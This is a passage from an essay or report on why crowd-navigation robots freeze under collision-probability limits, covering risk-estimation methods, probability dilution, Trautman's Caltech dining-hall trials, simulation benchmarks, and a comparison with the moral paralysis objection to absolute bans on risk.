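A forbidden plan can therefore become permissible if the robot waits for the person to come closer. Trautman's thesis describes a shortcut by Noel Du Toit and Joel Burdick that relies on this. The planner holds the spread constant at the size of the measurement error, on the ground that the robot will measure again before it meets the person. Another remedy is to look less far ahead, but a robot that does so can also fail to reach its goal. In a small test by Nayak and Eskandarian, a robot that predicted 1.6 seconds ahead never arrived. With a forecast of 3.2 seconds it arrived after travelling 17 metres, and with one of 4.8 seconds it took a more cautious path of 23 metres. The test used a safety rule other than a collision limit, so it is better evidence about forecast length than about collision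 limits.

### Why quick estimates overstate the risk

A planner still has to turn the spread of possible positions into a probability of collision. The one-dimensional example is easy because tables of the normal distribution give the answer. *U-OBCA* (2026), a paper on planning under uncertainty for vehicles, notes that the probability in its collision constraint has no explicit formula, so it replaces the constraint with an approximation that a computer can check quickly.

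How much this matters is clear from a comparison by Thomas, Mastrogiovanni and Baglietto (2021), in *Exact and Bounded Collision Probability for Motion Planning under Gaussian Uncertainty*. They placed a small robot, whose exact position was uncertain, near a fixed obstacle and estimated the chance of contact in several ways. The slow and reliable way is to add up the probability of every arrangement in which the two touch. This gave 5.7% and took more than four seconds, which is far too long for a planner that needs thousands of estimates per second. Most of the faster methods took a few thousandths of a second or less. With a limit of 9%, the robot's position was acceptable, but five established methods rejected it:

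| Method | Estimated chance of collision | Within a 9% limit? |
|---|---|---|
| Slow numerical calculation | 5.7% | Yes |
| Probability density at the robot's centre, times its volume | 10.3% | No |
| Rectangular boxes drawn around both objects | 15.8% | No |
| Flat boundary in place of the obstacle's curved one | 18.9% | No |
| Highest density on the robot's surface, times its volume | 71.7% | No |
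| Shapes enlarged to cover the likely positions | 100% | No |

Most of these methods are designed to overestimate the risk. If the estimate is certain to be at least as high as the true risk, a plan that passes the check is within the limit. The crudest method is to enlarge the shapes. It treats an object as filling the whole region where it is likely to be and then checks whether the enlarged shapes overlap, so the result can only be yes or no.

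Quick methods can also underestimate the probability of collision. The method that uses the density at the robot's centre overestimated it in the table, but can give far too low a figure when the robot's position is known well. In simulated drone flights with the two lowest levels of measurement noise, this method led to a crash every time. *Tight Collision Probability for UAV Motion Planning in Uncertain Environment* (2023) also reports that fast methods usually produce large errors, but it identifies an apparent oversight in the derivation of the "exact" formula that Thomas and colleagues propose as a replacement. The apparent oversight does not affect the 5.7%, which comes from the slow calculation.

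The flat boundary is popular and gives a simple rule. It counts any position on the far side of a straight line as a collision, including positions too far away for contact. To meet a 5% limit, the robot must stay at least the contact distance plus 1.645 standard deviations from a person's expected position. With a contact distance of half a metre and a standard deviation of one metre, that is 2.1 metres. In a corridor three metres wide, one person walking down the middle would leave no permitted route on either side.

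Nayak and Eskandarian use this flat-boundary rule and tested it in a three-metre corridor with two people walking one ahead of the other. Between 1.2 and 2.4 seconds into the run, the simulated robot could find no feasible plan and moved backwards. By 3.6 seconds it had found a way forward, and it eventually passed with 18 cm to spare. The trip took 16.4 seconds, compared with 6 seconds under a different safety rule. The two people's movements came from an earlier camera recording, so they could not have stepped aside for the robot.

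Combining risks along a path also overestimates the total. If a plan has 20 steps with a 0.5% chance of collision at each, adding the chances gives 10%, and treating the steps as independent gives 9.5%. But someone who is out of the way at one step is nearly always still out of the way a fraction of a second later, so the true risk could be little more than 0.5%. Thomas, Mastrogiovanni and Baglietto (2023), in *Safe Motion Planning with Environment Uncertainty*, recommend checking each step against the limit separately, as the planners of Trevisan and colleagues and of Serfling and colleagues do. However, a limit of 5% at each step does not keep the risk of the whole journey below 5%.

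### When more uncertainty lowers the estimate

So far, greater uncertainty has meant a higher estimated risk and a more timid robot. Past a certain point the effect reverses. Take the same person, expected one metre to the side of the robot's path, with contact if they come within half a metre, and let the standard deviation grow much further:

| Standard deviation of the person's sideways position | Estimated chance of collision | Within a 5% limit? |
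|---|---|---|
| 0.2 m | 0.6% | Yes |
| 1 m | 24% | No |
| 5 m | 8% | No |
| 10 m | 4% | Yes |

Contact is possible only in a strip extending half a metre on either side of the robot's path. When the standard deviation is 0.2 metres, nearly all the probability lies outside the strip, close to the one-metre mark. As the forecast widens, more of the probability falls inside the strip, and the estimated collision probability peaks at about 24% when the standard deviation is just under a metre. Beyond that, the probability spreads over more of the floor and the strip's share shrinks. A 5% limit forbids the plan when the standard deviation is between about 0.3 and 7.9 metres. It therefore permits the plan when the robot can predict the person's position to within a few centimetres, and also when it has almost no information about where the person is.

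Researchers who track satellites call this probability dilution. *Satellite Conjunction Analysis and the False Confidence Theorem* (Balch, Martin and Ferson, 2017) analyses it for two satellites about to pass close to each other. The paper's formula works in two dimensions, where dilution sets in sooner. Even if the best estimate is a head-on collision, the calculated risk falls below 5% once the standard deviation in each direction exceeds about 3.1 times the contact distance. For the robot and the pedestrian, that threshold is only about 1.6 metres. A forecast could spread that far in four seconds if the planner's estimate of the person's velocity had a standard deviation of 0.4 metres per second.

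The mathematics is correct, but Balch and colleagues say that whether a low figure of this kind is a good reason to go ahead depends on where the uncertainty comes from. Suppose two satellites are certain to collide, and the operator fires a faulty thruster that pushes one of them hard in a random direction. The push makes the satellite's path less predictable and really does make a collision less likely. If the operator instead recalculates the paths from worse tracking data, the calculated probability also falls, but the satellites still collide. The same goes for people. A child running about at random in a large playground is unlikely to be at any particular spot, but someone walking steadily towards a robot is no safer because its camera is dirty.

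A stricter limit does not solve this. A NASA group that monitors satellite encounters treats any calculated collision probability above 0.044% as high risk. Balch and colleagues calculate that this rule would flag 91% of impending head-on collisions when the uncertainty is ten times the combined size of the satellites, 65% when it is 20 times, and none beyond about 34 times. They conclude that no single limit can detect collisions with consistent reliability, because the right limit depends on the quality of the data.

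They propose acting whenever the region where one satellite might be overlaps the region where the other might be. This is much the same as enlarging the shapes, the method that put the small robot's chance of hitting an obstacle at 100% when the true figure was 5.7%. The flat boundary also resists dilution. With a standard deviation of ten metres, it puts the risk from the pedestrian at 48%, where the exact calculation gives 4%. The crude methods that make robots freeze therefore also keep them from treating uncertainty as safety, and an engineer who replaces these methods with a more exact calculation gives up some of that protection. A satellite operator can usually be this cautious because there is room to manoeuvre, but a robot in a cafeteria has much less room.

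### Checking predicted risks against collisions

A limit on collision probability corresponds to the actual risk only if the planner's probabilities are accurate. A planner is calibrated if collisions occur as often as it predicts, so about 3% of the moments to which it assigns a 3% risk should involve a collision. Few researchers had checked this for planners in motion before Serfling and colleagues did so in a simulation study in May 2026.

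In the simulation, a small wheeled robot had to travel 36 metres along a bare corridor six metres wide, at three levels of crowding. Pedestrians walked at about one metre per second, some along the corridor and some across it, and reacted to the robot as they would to any other object. The planner planned two seconds ahead and limited the probability of collision to 5%. Its forecast of where people would go and its estimate of the robot's position were both uncertain, and the position estimate drifted because the corridor had no landmarks.

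The researchers then deliberately miscalibrated each input. An overconfident input reports less uncertainty than it should, and an underconfident one reports more. For example, the overconfident forecast began with a standard deviation of about 1 cm for a person's position, and the underconfident one began with about 22 cm. They tried all four combinations and planned at least 100 runs of each setup. In the densest crowd the results were:

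| Forecast of people | Estimate of robot's position | Runs that reached the goal | Average time | Average predicted risk | Time steps in collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfident | Overconfident | 88% | 47 s | 0.09% | 4.8% |
| Overconfident | Underconfident | 47% | 47 s | 0.04% | 5.3% |
| Underconfident | Overconfident | 95% | 57 s | 1.59% | 4.1% |
| Underconfident | Underconfident | 67% | 47 s | 0.76% | 4.8% |

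Serfling and colleagues identify the result in the third row as the freezing robot problem. In that setup, the robot was cautious about people and sure of its own position, and it took ten seconds longer than in the other setups. In the medium crowd it took 63 seconds, compared with 44 to 46 seconds for the others. The robot kept moving at an average of 0.72 metres per second, so this is freezing only in the wide sense that includes needless evasive moves. It also reached the goal more often than in any other setup.

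The last row is their evidence for probability dilution. When the robot was also made less sure of its own position, it sped up, its predicted risk halved, and its success rate fell from 95% to 67%, although the added uncertainty should have made it more careful. The researchers attribute this to the two inflated uncertainties acting together. But the first two rows show an even larger drop, from 88% to 47%, when only the uncertainty about the robot's position was inflated, so inflating that one input seems to be enough to lower the success rate. Dilution could still be the reason, since a robot that might be anywhere in a wide area has a low calculated chance of touching a person at any one spot. The altered settings may also have made the position estimates worse, and the success rates alone are not enough to separate the two explanations. In the lightest crowd, the robot with both uncertainties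 inflated reached its goal in 98% of runs and had the lowest collision rate of the four.

In all four setups and at every level of crowding, the robot collided more often than its planner predicted. The gap was smallest when the forecast was underconfident, but even then the collision rate in the densest crowd was more than twice the predicted risk. When both inputs were overconfident, it was about 50 times the predicted risk. By contrast, Serfling and colleagues cite several earlier studies in which collisions were much rarer than the limit allowed, which had led researchers to consider these planners too conservative.

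Part of the gap may arise because the planner and the evaluation define a collision differently. According to the paper's formulas, the planner calculates the chance that a person is inside a square 0.8 metres wide, centred on the robot. The evaluation counts a collision whenever a person is within 0.8 metres of the robot's centre, a circle with about three times the area. Even a planner with perfect forecasts would therefore have predicted too few collisions. This difference could account for most of the gap in the third row, but not for a factor of 50.

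The study shows that a 5% limit can have very different results in practice. The average predicted risk was far below the limit in every setup, yet the robot spent between 4% and 5% of its time in collision. Adding uncertainty as a precaution made the robot slower in one case and its behavior riskier in another.

### Freezing with perfect foresight

Trautman's thesis contains a proof that better forecasts alone would not stop a non-cooperative planner from freezing. This holds even if the forecasts show exactly where everyone is going, which would leave no spread to accumulate and no need for approximations.

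The proof concerns a planner that minimises expected cost, which counts both route length and collisions. It begins by supposing that the planner knows every person's future path exactly, so the expected cost of a route is just its cost given those paths. Trautman then adds more people to the same area. Each one takes up some of the free space, so the lowest possible cost can only rise. As the paths fill the area, that cost rises without bound, which is the thesis's mathematical definition of the freezing robot problem. Trautman argues that putting the uncertainty back can only raise the cost further, because people might then be in even more places. Better forecasts can help only while the crowd stays below some density.

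The last step does not always hold, because uncertainty can lower the expected penalty for a collision, an effect called probability dilution. If a planner knows that someone will be standing in a doorway, the only route through it incurs the full penalty. If the planner has only a vague idea of where that person will be, the expected penalty is much smaller. Trautman and Patel, in *Real Time Crowd Navigation From First Principles of Probability Theory*, reproduce a more careful version of the argument, which compares averages. Over all the ways the crowd might move, a planner that knows the future does at least as well on average as one that doesn't, so no planner without foresight can have a lower average penalty. They say that this minimum can still be prohibitive in a dense crowd, not that it must be.

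The claim that the cost rises without bound also depends on adding people to a fixed area forever. People take up space, so a room can hold only so many, and the cost has a maximum. The important question is whether the cost becomes prohibitive at densities that occur in practice, which the proof does not establish. The arrangement of the crowd matters as well as its size. Forty people walking in two lanes may leave a wide gap between the lanes, while ten people milling about in a doorway leave none. A person's path also does not block the floor permanently, because a robot can cross it once the person has gone by.

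The proof depends mainly on the assumption that people's paths are fixed whatever the robot does. Its planner predicts those paths perfectly. But a planner that could perfectly predict what the diners in a real cafeteria would do would also predict that they would step aside if the robot approached, and it could plan to use the space they made. The proof therefore shows only that prediction may not help if it leaves out people's reactions to the robot. *TASC* (2026), a paper on service robots in crowds, still traces freezing to that omission.

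Trautman's planner has no collision limit, but the argument is simpler for a planner that has one. With perfect foresight, every plan has a collision probability of either zero or 100%. A row of people walking shoulder to shoulder down a corridor is enough to block the robot. Raising the limit from 5% to 50% would not help, because every path through the row would still have a predicted collision probability of 100%.

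## What trials with robots in crowds have found

The perfect-foresight proof does not show how crowded a real room has to be before a robot freezes, or whether a cooperative planner would get through the crowd. Trautman studied both questions in lunchtime trials at Caltech's Chandler dining hall over about three months.

### The Caltech dining-hall trials

The robot had to travel six metres across a 20-square-metre area between a buffet, a pizza counter and a soda fountain. People crossed it in every direction to get food. Signs at the doors warned them about the robot, but nobody told them how to behave around it. The conference version of *Robot navigation in dense human crowds* gives the number of diners as between five and thirty. Ceiling cameras tracked them, and the software considered only the five people the robot was most likely to hit. The robot's top speed was 0.3 metres per second,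 about a quarter of walking pace.

Diners could make room for the robot only if they noticed it. An early version had a camera on a single pole and was practically invisible in crowds denser than 0.3 people per square metre. Trautman then gave it roughly the shape of a human torso, a tablet computer for a face, and a sun hat.

Trautman compared four planners. The reactive planner drove straight ahead and controlled only its speed. About ten times a second, it predicted where people would be half a second later, rejected every speed with an estimated collision probability above 0.3, and picked the fastest that remained. The non-cooperative planner could steer, and it predicted each diner's path using data on where people in the cafeteria tended to go. The other two were cooperative. The simpler one assumed each diner was heading for a single known destination, and the fuller one allowed for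 several. Six people also drove the robot by remote control to give an upper bound on what a planner might achieve. Trautman recorded 488 runs out of about 800 attempts.

Only the reactive planner had a collision limit, which was 30%, six times the limit that Trevisan and colleagues set. Even so, the robot could make no progress through crowds averaging more than 0.55 people per square metre. When a run began in a denser crowd, the robot hardly moved until some of the diners had left. The 30% figure is only approximate, because Trautman multiplied the probability density at the robot's position by the robot's area, which is an unreliable shortcut. The robot also could not steer, so one person standing in its way could hold it up. A collision limit can therefore stop a robot in a real crowd, but a planner that could go around people might have coped with a higher density.

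### Why runs ended in an emergency stop

Trautman followed within a few metres of the robot on every run, ready to stop it, and counted a run as unsafe if that became necessary. The rule was to stop the robot if it came within a metre of a person or a wall and nothing seemed to be happening to prevent a collision. For the three planners that could steer, the results were:

| Planner | Runs | Unsafe runs | Unsafe share | Unsafe share with the same mix of crowds |
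|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-cooperative | 126 | 80 | 63% | 63% |
| Simpler cooperative | 89 | 25 | 28% | 42% |
| Fuller cooperative | 108 | 21 | 19% | 32% |

The last column adjusts for crowd density, because the cooperative planners ran in thinner crowds. Trautman groups the runs by density, and 58 of the non-cooperative planner's 126 runs fall in the four densest groups, compared with 21 of the fuller cooperative planner's 108. The column applies each planner's failure rate at each density to the crowds that the non-cooperative planner faced. With this adjustment, the fuller cooperative planner was unsafe about half as often as the non-cooperative one, compared with less than a third as often in the raw figures.

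Even this advantage disappeared in crowds of roughly 0.8 people per square metre or more. The non-cooperative planner was unsafe in 15 of 16 runs, the simpler cooperative planner in 11 of 14, and the fuller cooperative planner in all five. The remote drivers also found it extremely difficult to get through these crowds.

An emergency stop shows only that Trautman judged a collision was coming. Trautman made that judgement on every run and had developed the cooperative planners, so the judgements could have unintentionally favoured them. Trautman also acknowledges that having someone walk so close to the robot probably affected how diners behaved. The 488 runs exclude nearly 40% of the attempts, which could bias the comparison if more attempts were excluded for some planners than for others.

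The non-cooperative planner often failed because it had trouble finding a path that it rated as safe through the middle of the room. It kept close to the walls instead, where the robot's movements were not precise enough to avoid a collision. This is freezing in the wider sense, whereas the reactive planner stopped completely. The 63% figure therefore depends partly on the room. In an open square, the non-cooperative planner might only have taken a longer route. When the diners stood at the edges and left the middle of the room clear, it crossed in a reasonable time.

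The best evidence that cooperation mattered is that the simpler cooperative planner got into trouble less often than the non-cooperative planner, even though it had a cruder model of where each diner was going. The comparison is imperfect because the two planners also chose their paths by different methods.

The thesis reports that the fuller cooperative planner performed about as well as the remote drivers at densities near one person per square metre. The journal version, *Robot navigation in dense human crowds*, lowers that density to nearly 0.8, which is easier to reconcile with the emergency stops. The comparison is about speed. The trials did not measure how safe the human drivers were, because by definition those drivers never needed an emergency stop.

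The cooperative robot may also have benefited from turning on the spot to look for a gap when it could not go forward, while the reactive robot stood still. Trautman thought that people would find a motionless robot hard to interpret, since it might be waiting for them or switched off. One diner kept stepping sideways with the turning robot, always staying in front of it, in what the team called the "robot dance".

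### Trials in which better prediction made little difference

Poddar, Mavrogiannis and Srinivasa (2023), in *From Crowd Motion Prediction to Robot Navigation in Crowds*, found that more accurate predictions of people's movements did not clearly improve a robot's navigation in a laboratory. A self-balancing robot had to cross a space of 3.6 by 4.5 metres while up to three people walked through it. One version of its planner assumed that everyone would keep the same speed and direction. Another used a neural network that predicted the movements of the people and the robot together. When three people walked naturally, the network's predictions were off by 26 cm on average, compared with 39 cm for the simpler assumption. But there was no statistically significant difference in how close the robot came to people or how long it took to cross. There was also no significant difference in either measure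 when one person walked straight ahead regardless of the robot, or when one person suddenly turned back.

Poddar and colleagues suggest that even the better predictions were too inaccurate for such a tight space. They also point out that the network's forecast of people's movements was likely to hold only if the robot moved as the network predicted, and the planner sometimes chose a different movement. The experiment had only 10 or 20 runs per planner in each condition, so it could have missed a moderate difference. There were also fewer than 0.2 people per square metre, and the robot planned one second ahead, a short enough time for even a crude forecast to be fairly good. Robots are less likely to freeze in those conditions than in a packed cafeteria.

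In *Characterizing the Complexity of Social Robot Navigation Scenarios*, Stratton, Hauser and Mavrogiannis (2024) compared eight steering methods in simulation, at densities from 0.05 to 0.35 people per square metre. In the easier settings, even a robot that drove straight towards its goal and ignored everyone was moderately successful. A reactive planner that looked only one step ahead did about as well as more elaborate methods and took less time, though it passed closer to people. Every method got worse as the crowd grew denser, and the three planners that relied on forecasts of people's paths declined steeply. Two of those three used the same kind of neural network as Poddar and colleagues.

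These results conflict less with the Caltech trials than they seem to. People may move aside for a robot whether or not its planner predicts that they will. A robot whose planner looks only a fraction of a second ahead drives up to people and can pass when they move. One whose planner looks further ahead and assumes that people's paths are fixed may never get close enough for them to make way. Predicting cooperation can avoid this problem, and so can looking less far ahead, unless the crowd is dense enough to block the robot's path even for the next half-second, as happened with the reactive planner in the dining hall.

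Few experiments have tested robots in dense crowds. Of the 40 experiments with real robots that Stratton and colleagues list, only four, including Trautman's, had more than 0.25 people per square metre. In most real-world studies, the researchers told participants to walk cooperatively. The robots were usually much slower than the people, and in the videos the people often avoided the robots rather than the other way round.

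### How simulated people treat the robot

Researchers do most of their testing in simulation, where they have to decide whether the simulated people react to the robot. In CrowdNav++, a common benchmark, the people ignore it. *Diffusion Policies for Short-Horizon Planning in Robot Crowd Navigation* (Li and Garcke, 2026) describes a setup in which 20 people walk around a 12-metre square, avoiding one another but not the robot. This prevents a planner from scoring well by barging through a crowd that always gives way. But it also makes the non-cooperative planner's central assumption true, because nobody will make room for the robot. A robot that stops for that reason is therefore correct, and a cooperative planner has nothing to gain.

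Li and Garcke found that many robots had succeeded in this benchmark by leaving the square and going around the crowd. This happened in 16% of the successful runs of the benchmark's own learned planner and 32% of those of ORCA, a standard method that assumes each party will do half the work of avoiding a collision. When Li and Garcke put walls around the square and retrained the learned planner, its success rate was 74.5%, compared with the 87% its developers had reported without walls. ORCA's success rate with walls was only 47%. The detours resemble the wall-hugging at Caltech, except that the benchmark had counted them as successes.

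Simulated people can also avoid robots more reliably than real people do. Poddar and colleagues cite an earlier finding by Mavrogiannis and others that when everyone in a simulated crowd follows ORCA, a robot that doesn't try to avoid anyone is safer than one that follows ORCA itself, because the people do all the avoiding. Trautman tried a method closely related to ORCA in the dining hall and gave up because the robot was unsafe even with a single pedestrian, partly due to noise in the tracking data.

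The simulated people in *TASC* fall between these extremes. They react to the robot only if it is in front of them and within two metres, and they steer around it without slowing down. The robot learned by trial and error and was penalised as much for running out of time as for hitting somebody. It ran out of time in fewer than 0.5% of runs, but it hit a person in 4.5% of runs with five people in the room and in 17.4% with ten.

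In runs with ten people, most collisions involved a person approaching faster than the robot, and in 38% of collisions the robot was moving at less than 0.2 metres per second. The researchers then added a rule that stopped the robot whenever a collision might be less than two seconds away. With ten people, collisions rose to 30.9% of runs and timeouts to 14%, because people walked into the stopped robot, so a robot trained in this simulation gains little by waiting. The researchers think a brief stop would be the safer failure among real people, so they do not recommend the low timeout rate as a target.

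### Less freezing, but still many collisions

Zhang, Xu and Aggarwal (2026), in *Don't Freeze, Don't Crash*, tested a learned planner in simulated crowds denser than those it was trained on, with up to 21 people in a three-metre square (2.3 per square metre) rather than 11 to 16. Two features helped the planner cope with the change. It received detailed information only about the nearest people, always listed in order of distance, so the input looked much the same however many others were present. Unlike a fixed collision limit, the training penalty for being close to people also adjusted for density, shrinking as the crowd around the robot thickened so that the total did not grow merely because more people were nearby.

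In tests by Zhang and colleagues, a robot using their new planner reached its goal without touching anyone in 96.2% of runs with 11 people and 86.4% with 21. ORCA's success rate fell from 95.2% to 74.8%, and it froze more often as the crowd grew. It had the exact position and velocity of every person, so poor measurements cannot explain its freezing. The lead of more than 60 percentage points that Zhang and colleagues report over learned planners applies only to two older ones. A third, which received the same information about nearby people as the new planner, trailed it by about 12 points in the densest crowd.

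The new planner spent less than 1% of its time almost stationary and reached its goal in more than 98% of runs at every density. In the densest crowd, the robot hit somebody before reaching the goal in about one run in eight. A timeout rate like the one in *TASC* doesn't measure time spent stationary, since a robot can pause many times and still arrive before the deadline.

The collision rates are hard to compare too. The room in *TASC* had at most 0.1 people per square metre, less than a twentieth of the density in the hardest test by Zhang and colleagues, yet a larger share of the runs in *TASC* ended in a collision. If the people in Zhang's test were as wide as those in *TASC*, 21 of them would cover two thirds of the floor, so they were presumably smaller. Trautman described one person per square metre in the dining hall as a shoulder-to-shoulder crowd. A planner that succeeds in simulation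 at more than twice that density has not necessarily solved the problem that every planner at Caltech failed to solve.

### Recent trials among the public

Several research groups have since taken robots into public places, mostly to show that their systems work outside a simulator. *Learning Robot Visual Navigation in Crowds via Intention-Aware Scene Representations* (2026) describes demonstrations in an outdoor gym, a subway station and a shopping mall, including a 109-metre journey. *Human-Human & Human-Robot Interaction Transformer (H2INT) for Robot Navigation* (2026) shows one collision-free run at an indoor exhibition and notes that larger field studies with measured results are still needed.

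*HiCrowd* (2026) reports a more systematic trial in a science museum during a holiday. The robot crossed a busy area 20 times at up to one metre per second, often with about ten people in its way, and the researchers saw no collisions or freezing. For safety, the robot moved on its own only while a supervisor held a handle on top of it, so visitors may have made room for the supervisor. The number of trials is also small. A robot with a 10% chance of failing on each crossing would still have about a 12% chance of completing 20 in a row.

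## How far the frozen robot fits the moral argument

A robot that freezes at the edge of a cafeteria gets there by steps much like those of the paralysis objection. For a planner with a 5% collision limit, they are:

1. The robot must not hit anyone, however much time that would save.
2. If that is so, the robot must not follow any plan with more than a 5% estimated chance of hitting someone, however much time the plan would save.
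3. At lunchtime, every plan that takes the robot forward has more than a 5% estimated chance of hitting someone.
4. So the robot must not go forward.

| Step | Paralysis objection | Frozen robot | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ban | No killing, whatever the benefit | No collisions, whatever the benefit | Same form, but "collision" covers far more |
| From the ban to risk | Any chance of killing counts | Only estimated chances above 5% count | Partial |
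| The facts | Nearly every act carries some chance of killing | In a dense crowd, every forward plan exceeds 5% | Depends on the planner's estimates |
| The result | Nearly every act is wrong | The robot may only stop | Partial |

The ban takes the same form in both arguments. Saved time counts only for plans that are already under the risk limit. If a hospital robot's plan has an estimated risk of 6%, which is over the limit, the robot may not go, whether it is carrying laundry or taking blood to an operating theatre.

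The limit also applies to each plan separately. If one route has a 6% chance of a collision and another has a 40% chance, the limit rules out both and gives no reason to prefer the first. Lee-Stronach distinguishes properties an act has by itself from those it has only in relation to the alternatives, and exceeding the limit is a property of the first kind. Frank Jackson and Michael Smith, whom Lee-Stronach quotes, consider this independence from the alternatives the distinctive feature of absolutism in Kant and the Catholic tradition. If absolutism did not require it, almost every moral theory would be absolutist, since even utilitarianism absolutely forbids doing less good than one could.

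Both arguments apply in ordinary situations. Gerdes and Thornton (2016), in *Implementable Ethics for Autonomous Vehicles*, simulate a car with an obstacle in its lane on a two-lane road. If the program treats the lane boundaries as constraints that the car may never cross, the car brakes to a stop and is "unable to move". Human drivers cross the line every day to get round double-parked vans. The example involves no probabilities, so a strict rule can immobilise a machine even when there are no risks to add up.

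A robot can avoid freezing if its safety rule can be relaxed. In a simulated factory described in *EvoPlan* (2026), the planner kept the robot 1.2 metres from everyone when it could. Once there was more than about one person per 60 square metres, it could find no route that kept this distance, so the robot passed closer to people to keep moving. If the rule had been strict, the robot would have been stuck in a building that most people would call nearly empty.

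The moral conclusion is harder to accept than the one about the robot. It is absurd to conclude that nearly every act is wrong, so philosophers use that conclusion as an argument against whatever led to it. But it might be true that a robot should not cross a cafeteria at noon. Zhang and colleagues record time spent almost stationary as a sign of an overcautious planner, yet someone who cares little about late deliveries could agree that the robot should not cross and keep the strict limit on risk.

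### Why a limit above zero can still stop everything

The threshold view is supposed to avoid paralysis, and it does for everyday acts such as making toast. If each slice carries a one-in-a-billion chance of killing a neighbour, someone with a 5% limit could make about 51 million slices before the combined risk reached that limit. The robot has the same limit but can't cross a room, because six people with a 1% risk each are enough to exceed it.

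A threshold therefore prevents paralysis only where unavoidable risks are well below it. Raising the threshold helps only up to a point. Trautman's reactive planner, which could not steer, still got stuck even when the limit was 30%.

Moral thresholds are usually less likely to rule out every option, since they concern deaths or serious wrongs, which are much rarer than bumps. But people can end up in the robot's position. The driver with failed brakes must steer towards either an 8% or a 30% chance of killing someone, and both exceed a 5% threshold. The driver is worse off than the robot in one respect, because planners normally let a robot stop even when stopping has not passed the check. For instance, Trautman's planner chose a speed of zero whenever it rated every available speed, including zero, as unsafe.

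This is a problem for anyone who adopts the threshold view because they think it always permits some action, but not for someone who adopts it only as a sensible rule for ordinary life and expects to need another rule in emergencies.

### Mistaken estimates and unresponsive people

The paralysis objection barely depends on anyone getting the probabilities right. Huemer takes these to be the probabilities supported by a person's evidence. Suppose someone believes making toast is ten times as dangerous as their evidence suggests. Correcting the mistake leaves a small chance of a fatal fire, so a ban on any chance of killing still forbids making toast.

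When the limit is above zero, a mistake of that size can determine whether the robot freezes. Thomas and colleagues found that quick estimates of collision probability can put a robot over its limit when the true risk is under it. When a robot freezes for this reason, the third step of the robot's argument is false, and a better calculation would let it move under the same rule. Likewise, if someone refuses to drive because they think one trip in ten kills a pedestrian, the problem is their belief about driving, not the ban on killing.

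A planner can also underestimate risk. The simulated robot that Serfling and colleagues tested collided more often than its planner predicted, so accurate probabilities might have ruled out more of its plans.

The perfect-foresight proof shows that a robot can also freeze when its planner has no uncertainty at all, if the planner treats everyone's path as fixed. Aversion to risk can't explain that. The planner is wrong about people, because it assumes they won't react to the robot. Trautman writes that such a robot "essentially believes itself invisible".

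Sun, Trautman and Murphey (2024), in *Human Robot Pacing Mismatch*, illustrate this with a robot and one pedestrian who approach a doorway from opposite sides. The doorway is wide enough for both. They compare three planners, each of which has to keep to a safety threshold:

- The first predicts the pedestrian's path and then plans around it. It expects the pedestrian to walk straight through without leaving any room, so the robot dodges.
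- The second works out both paths together, but assumes that the pedestrian's willingness to give way stays as it was on the open floor. It predicts that the pedestrian will slow down and then dash for the gap, and it plans a similarly aggressive move for the robot.
- The third lets both parties' willingness to give way change as they get closer, and the two pass through side by side.

The prediction changes the robot's behaviour here, since all the planners keep the safety requirement. The example is only a worked illustration, with no real pedestrian, but it is useful because it involves one person in a doorway rather than a crowd. Sun and colleagues argue that freezing at high densities is the extreme case of a wider problem. They cite the Caltech trials, where performance was already about three times worse at densities of 0.2 to 0.55 people per square metre, though the robot stopped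 completely only at 0.55.

The moral argument does not rest on a similar mistake. A driver who remembers that pedestrians look before they cross should lower the estimated chance of killing one, but the chance never falls to zero. Accounting for cooperation can therefore free a robot, but it does not weaken the paralysis objection. It does help the threshold view, because everyday risks stay small largely through other people's care.

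### What a collision limit leaves out

A collision limit comes close to forbidding a robot from ever brushing against someone, whatever good it would do. Hardly any moral theory holds a person to such a rule, even in a queue. The formula used by Trevisan and colleagues tests only whether the distance between the robot and each person stays greater than the sum of their radii. It does not include speed, weight or injury. Contact with a robot as slow as Trautman's would usually be a nudge, while contact with a fast delivery vehicle could be fatal, but each counts as one collision.

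A limit on the probability of collision also ignores the number of victims. Huemer raises a similar problem for applying a threshold to each possible victim separately. In the war example with a 10% threshold, the soldier who is forbidden to shoot the enemy leader's brother is still allowed to bomb a building with 500 people inside when there is a 10% chance that all of them are non-combatants. A 5% collision limit would likewise allow a 4.9% chance of driving into a tour group but forbid a 5.1% chance of catching one person's sleeve.

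Gerdes and Thornton deliberately replace "harm" with "collision" because a car can't predict injuries with any confidence. Its sensors may not even reveal whether a cyclist is wearing a helmet. It can recognise pedestrians, vehicles and other objects fairly well, so they propose that it should avoid hitting them in that order of priority. They admit that this could sometimes spare a pedestrian a minor injury but cause property damage that costs society more. They think people might accept such results in exchange for a clear rule. The ban is broad because the sensors are limited, and it doesn't imply that all collisions are equally bad.

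Consent makes no difference to a collision limit, though it matters a great deal in ethics. In *A safety-case approach to the ethics of autonomous vehicles*, Menon and Alexander count informed consent and acceptance of risk among the most important questions about such vehicles. A diner who sees the robot coming and waves it past has accepted a small chance of being bumped. Most people who believe in rights against risk would say this consent changes what the robot may do, but it may not lower the estimated probability of contact.

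A collision limit also leaves out fault, since contact counts the same whether the robot drives into a person or the person walks into the robot. Gerdes and Thornton come closer to ordinary morality by suggesting that a car should be responsible for not initiating a collision.

The robot's argument starts from a strict limit on the probability of contact, which is much easier to reject than a ban on killing. If engineers limited the probability of injury instead, a light, slow robot might have plenty of feasible plans in the same cafeteria. If so, the robot froze because its rule was too broad, and that need not trouble a philosopher who defends an absolute ban on killing.

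### Whether a collision limit is a moral rule at all

An engineer might object that the comparison reads too much into a program setting. The risk limit is a number someone typed in, like the maximum current for a motor. A robot has no duties, so it isn't obeying a moral constraint when it stops.

Gerdes and Thornton give some reasons to resist this. They match the costs a planner minimises with consequentialism, and its constraints with deontology, the family of moral theories that includes bans on certain kinds of act. They leave open whether a machine can behave morally, but expect courts and the public to judge the priorities programmers give it. On this view, the people who set the limit hold the moral position. An engineer who decides that no delivery is worth a 6% chance of hitting a diner has decided how to treat the diners, even if the decision felt like adjusting a setting.

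But you can't tell from the form of a rule why someone chose it. Gerdes and Thornton point out that the same mathematics also represents the limits of a car's brakes and engine. They prefer a constraint to an enormous penalty partly because, when one penalty is many times larger than the rest, the calculation can produce sudden, extreme commands. An engineer who sets a firm limit to avoid this need not be an absolutist. The same engineer may believe that a small risk of a bump is worth taking for a good enough reason, but not trust the planner to work out when.

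Lee-Stronach distinguishes a decision rule, which settles what is right, from a decision procedure, which is a set of usable instructions for finding it. A collision limit makes most sense as a procedure. A consequentialist could adopt one, reasoning that robots with firm limits do less damage over the years than robots that weigh every case. If such a robot freezes when it ought to cross, the procedure has given the wrong answer, but that doesn't count against consequentialism. An absolutist can say the same about a robot built to follow an absolute ban, so a frozen robot can't refute either theory.

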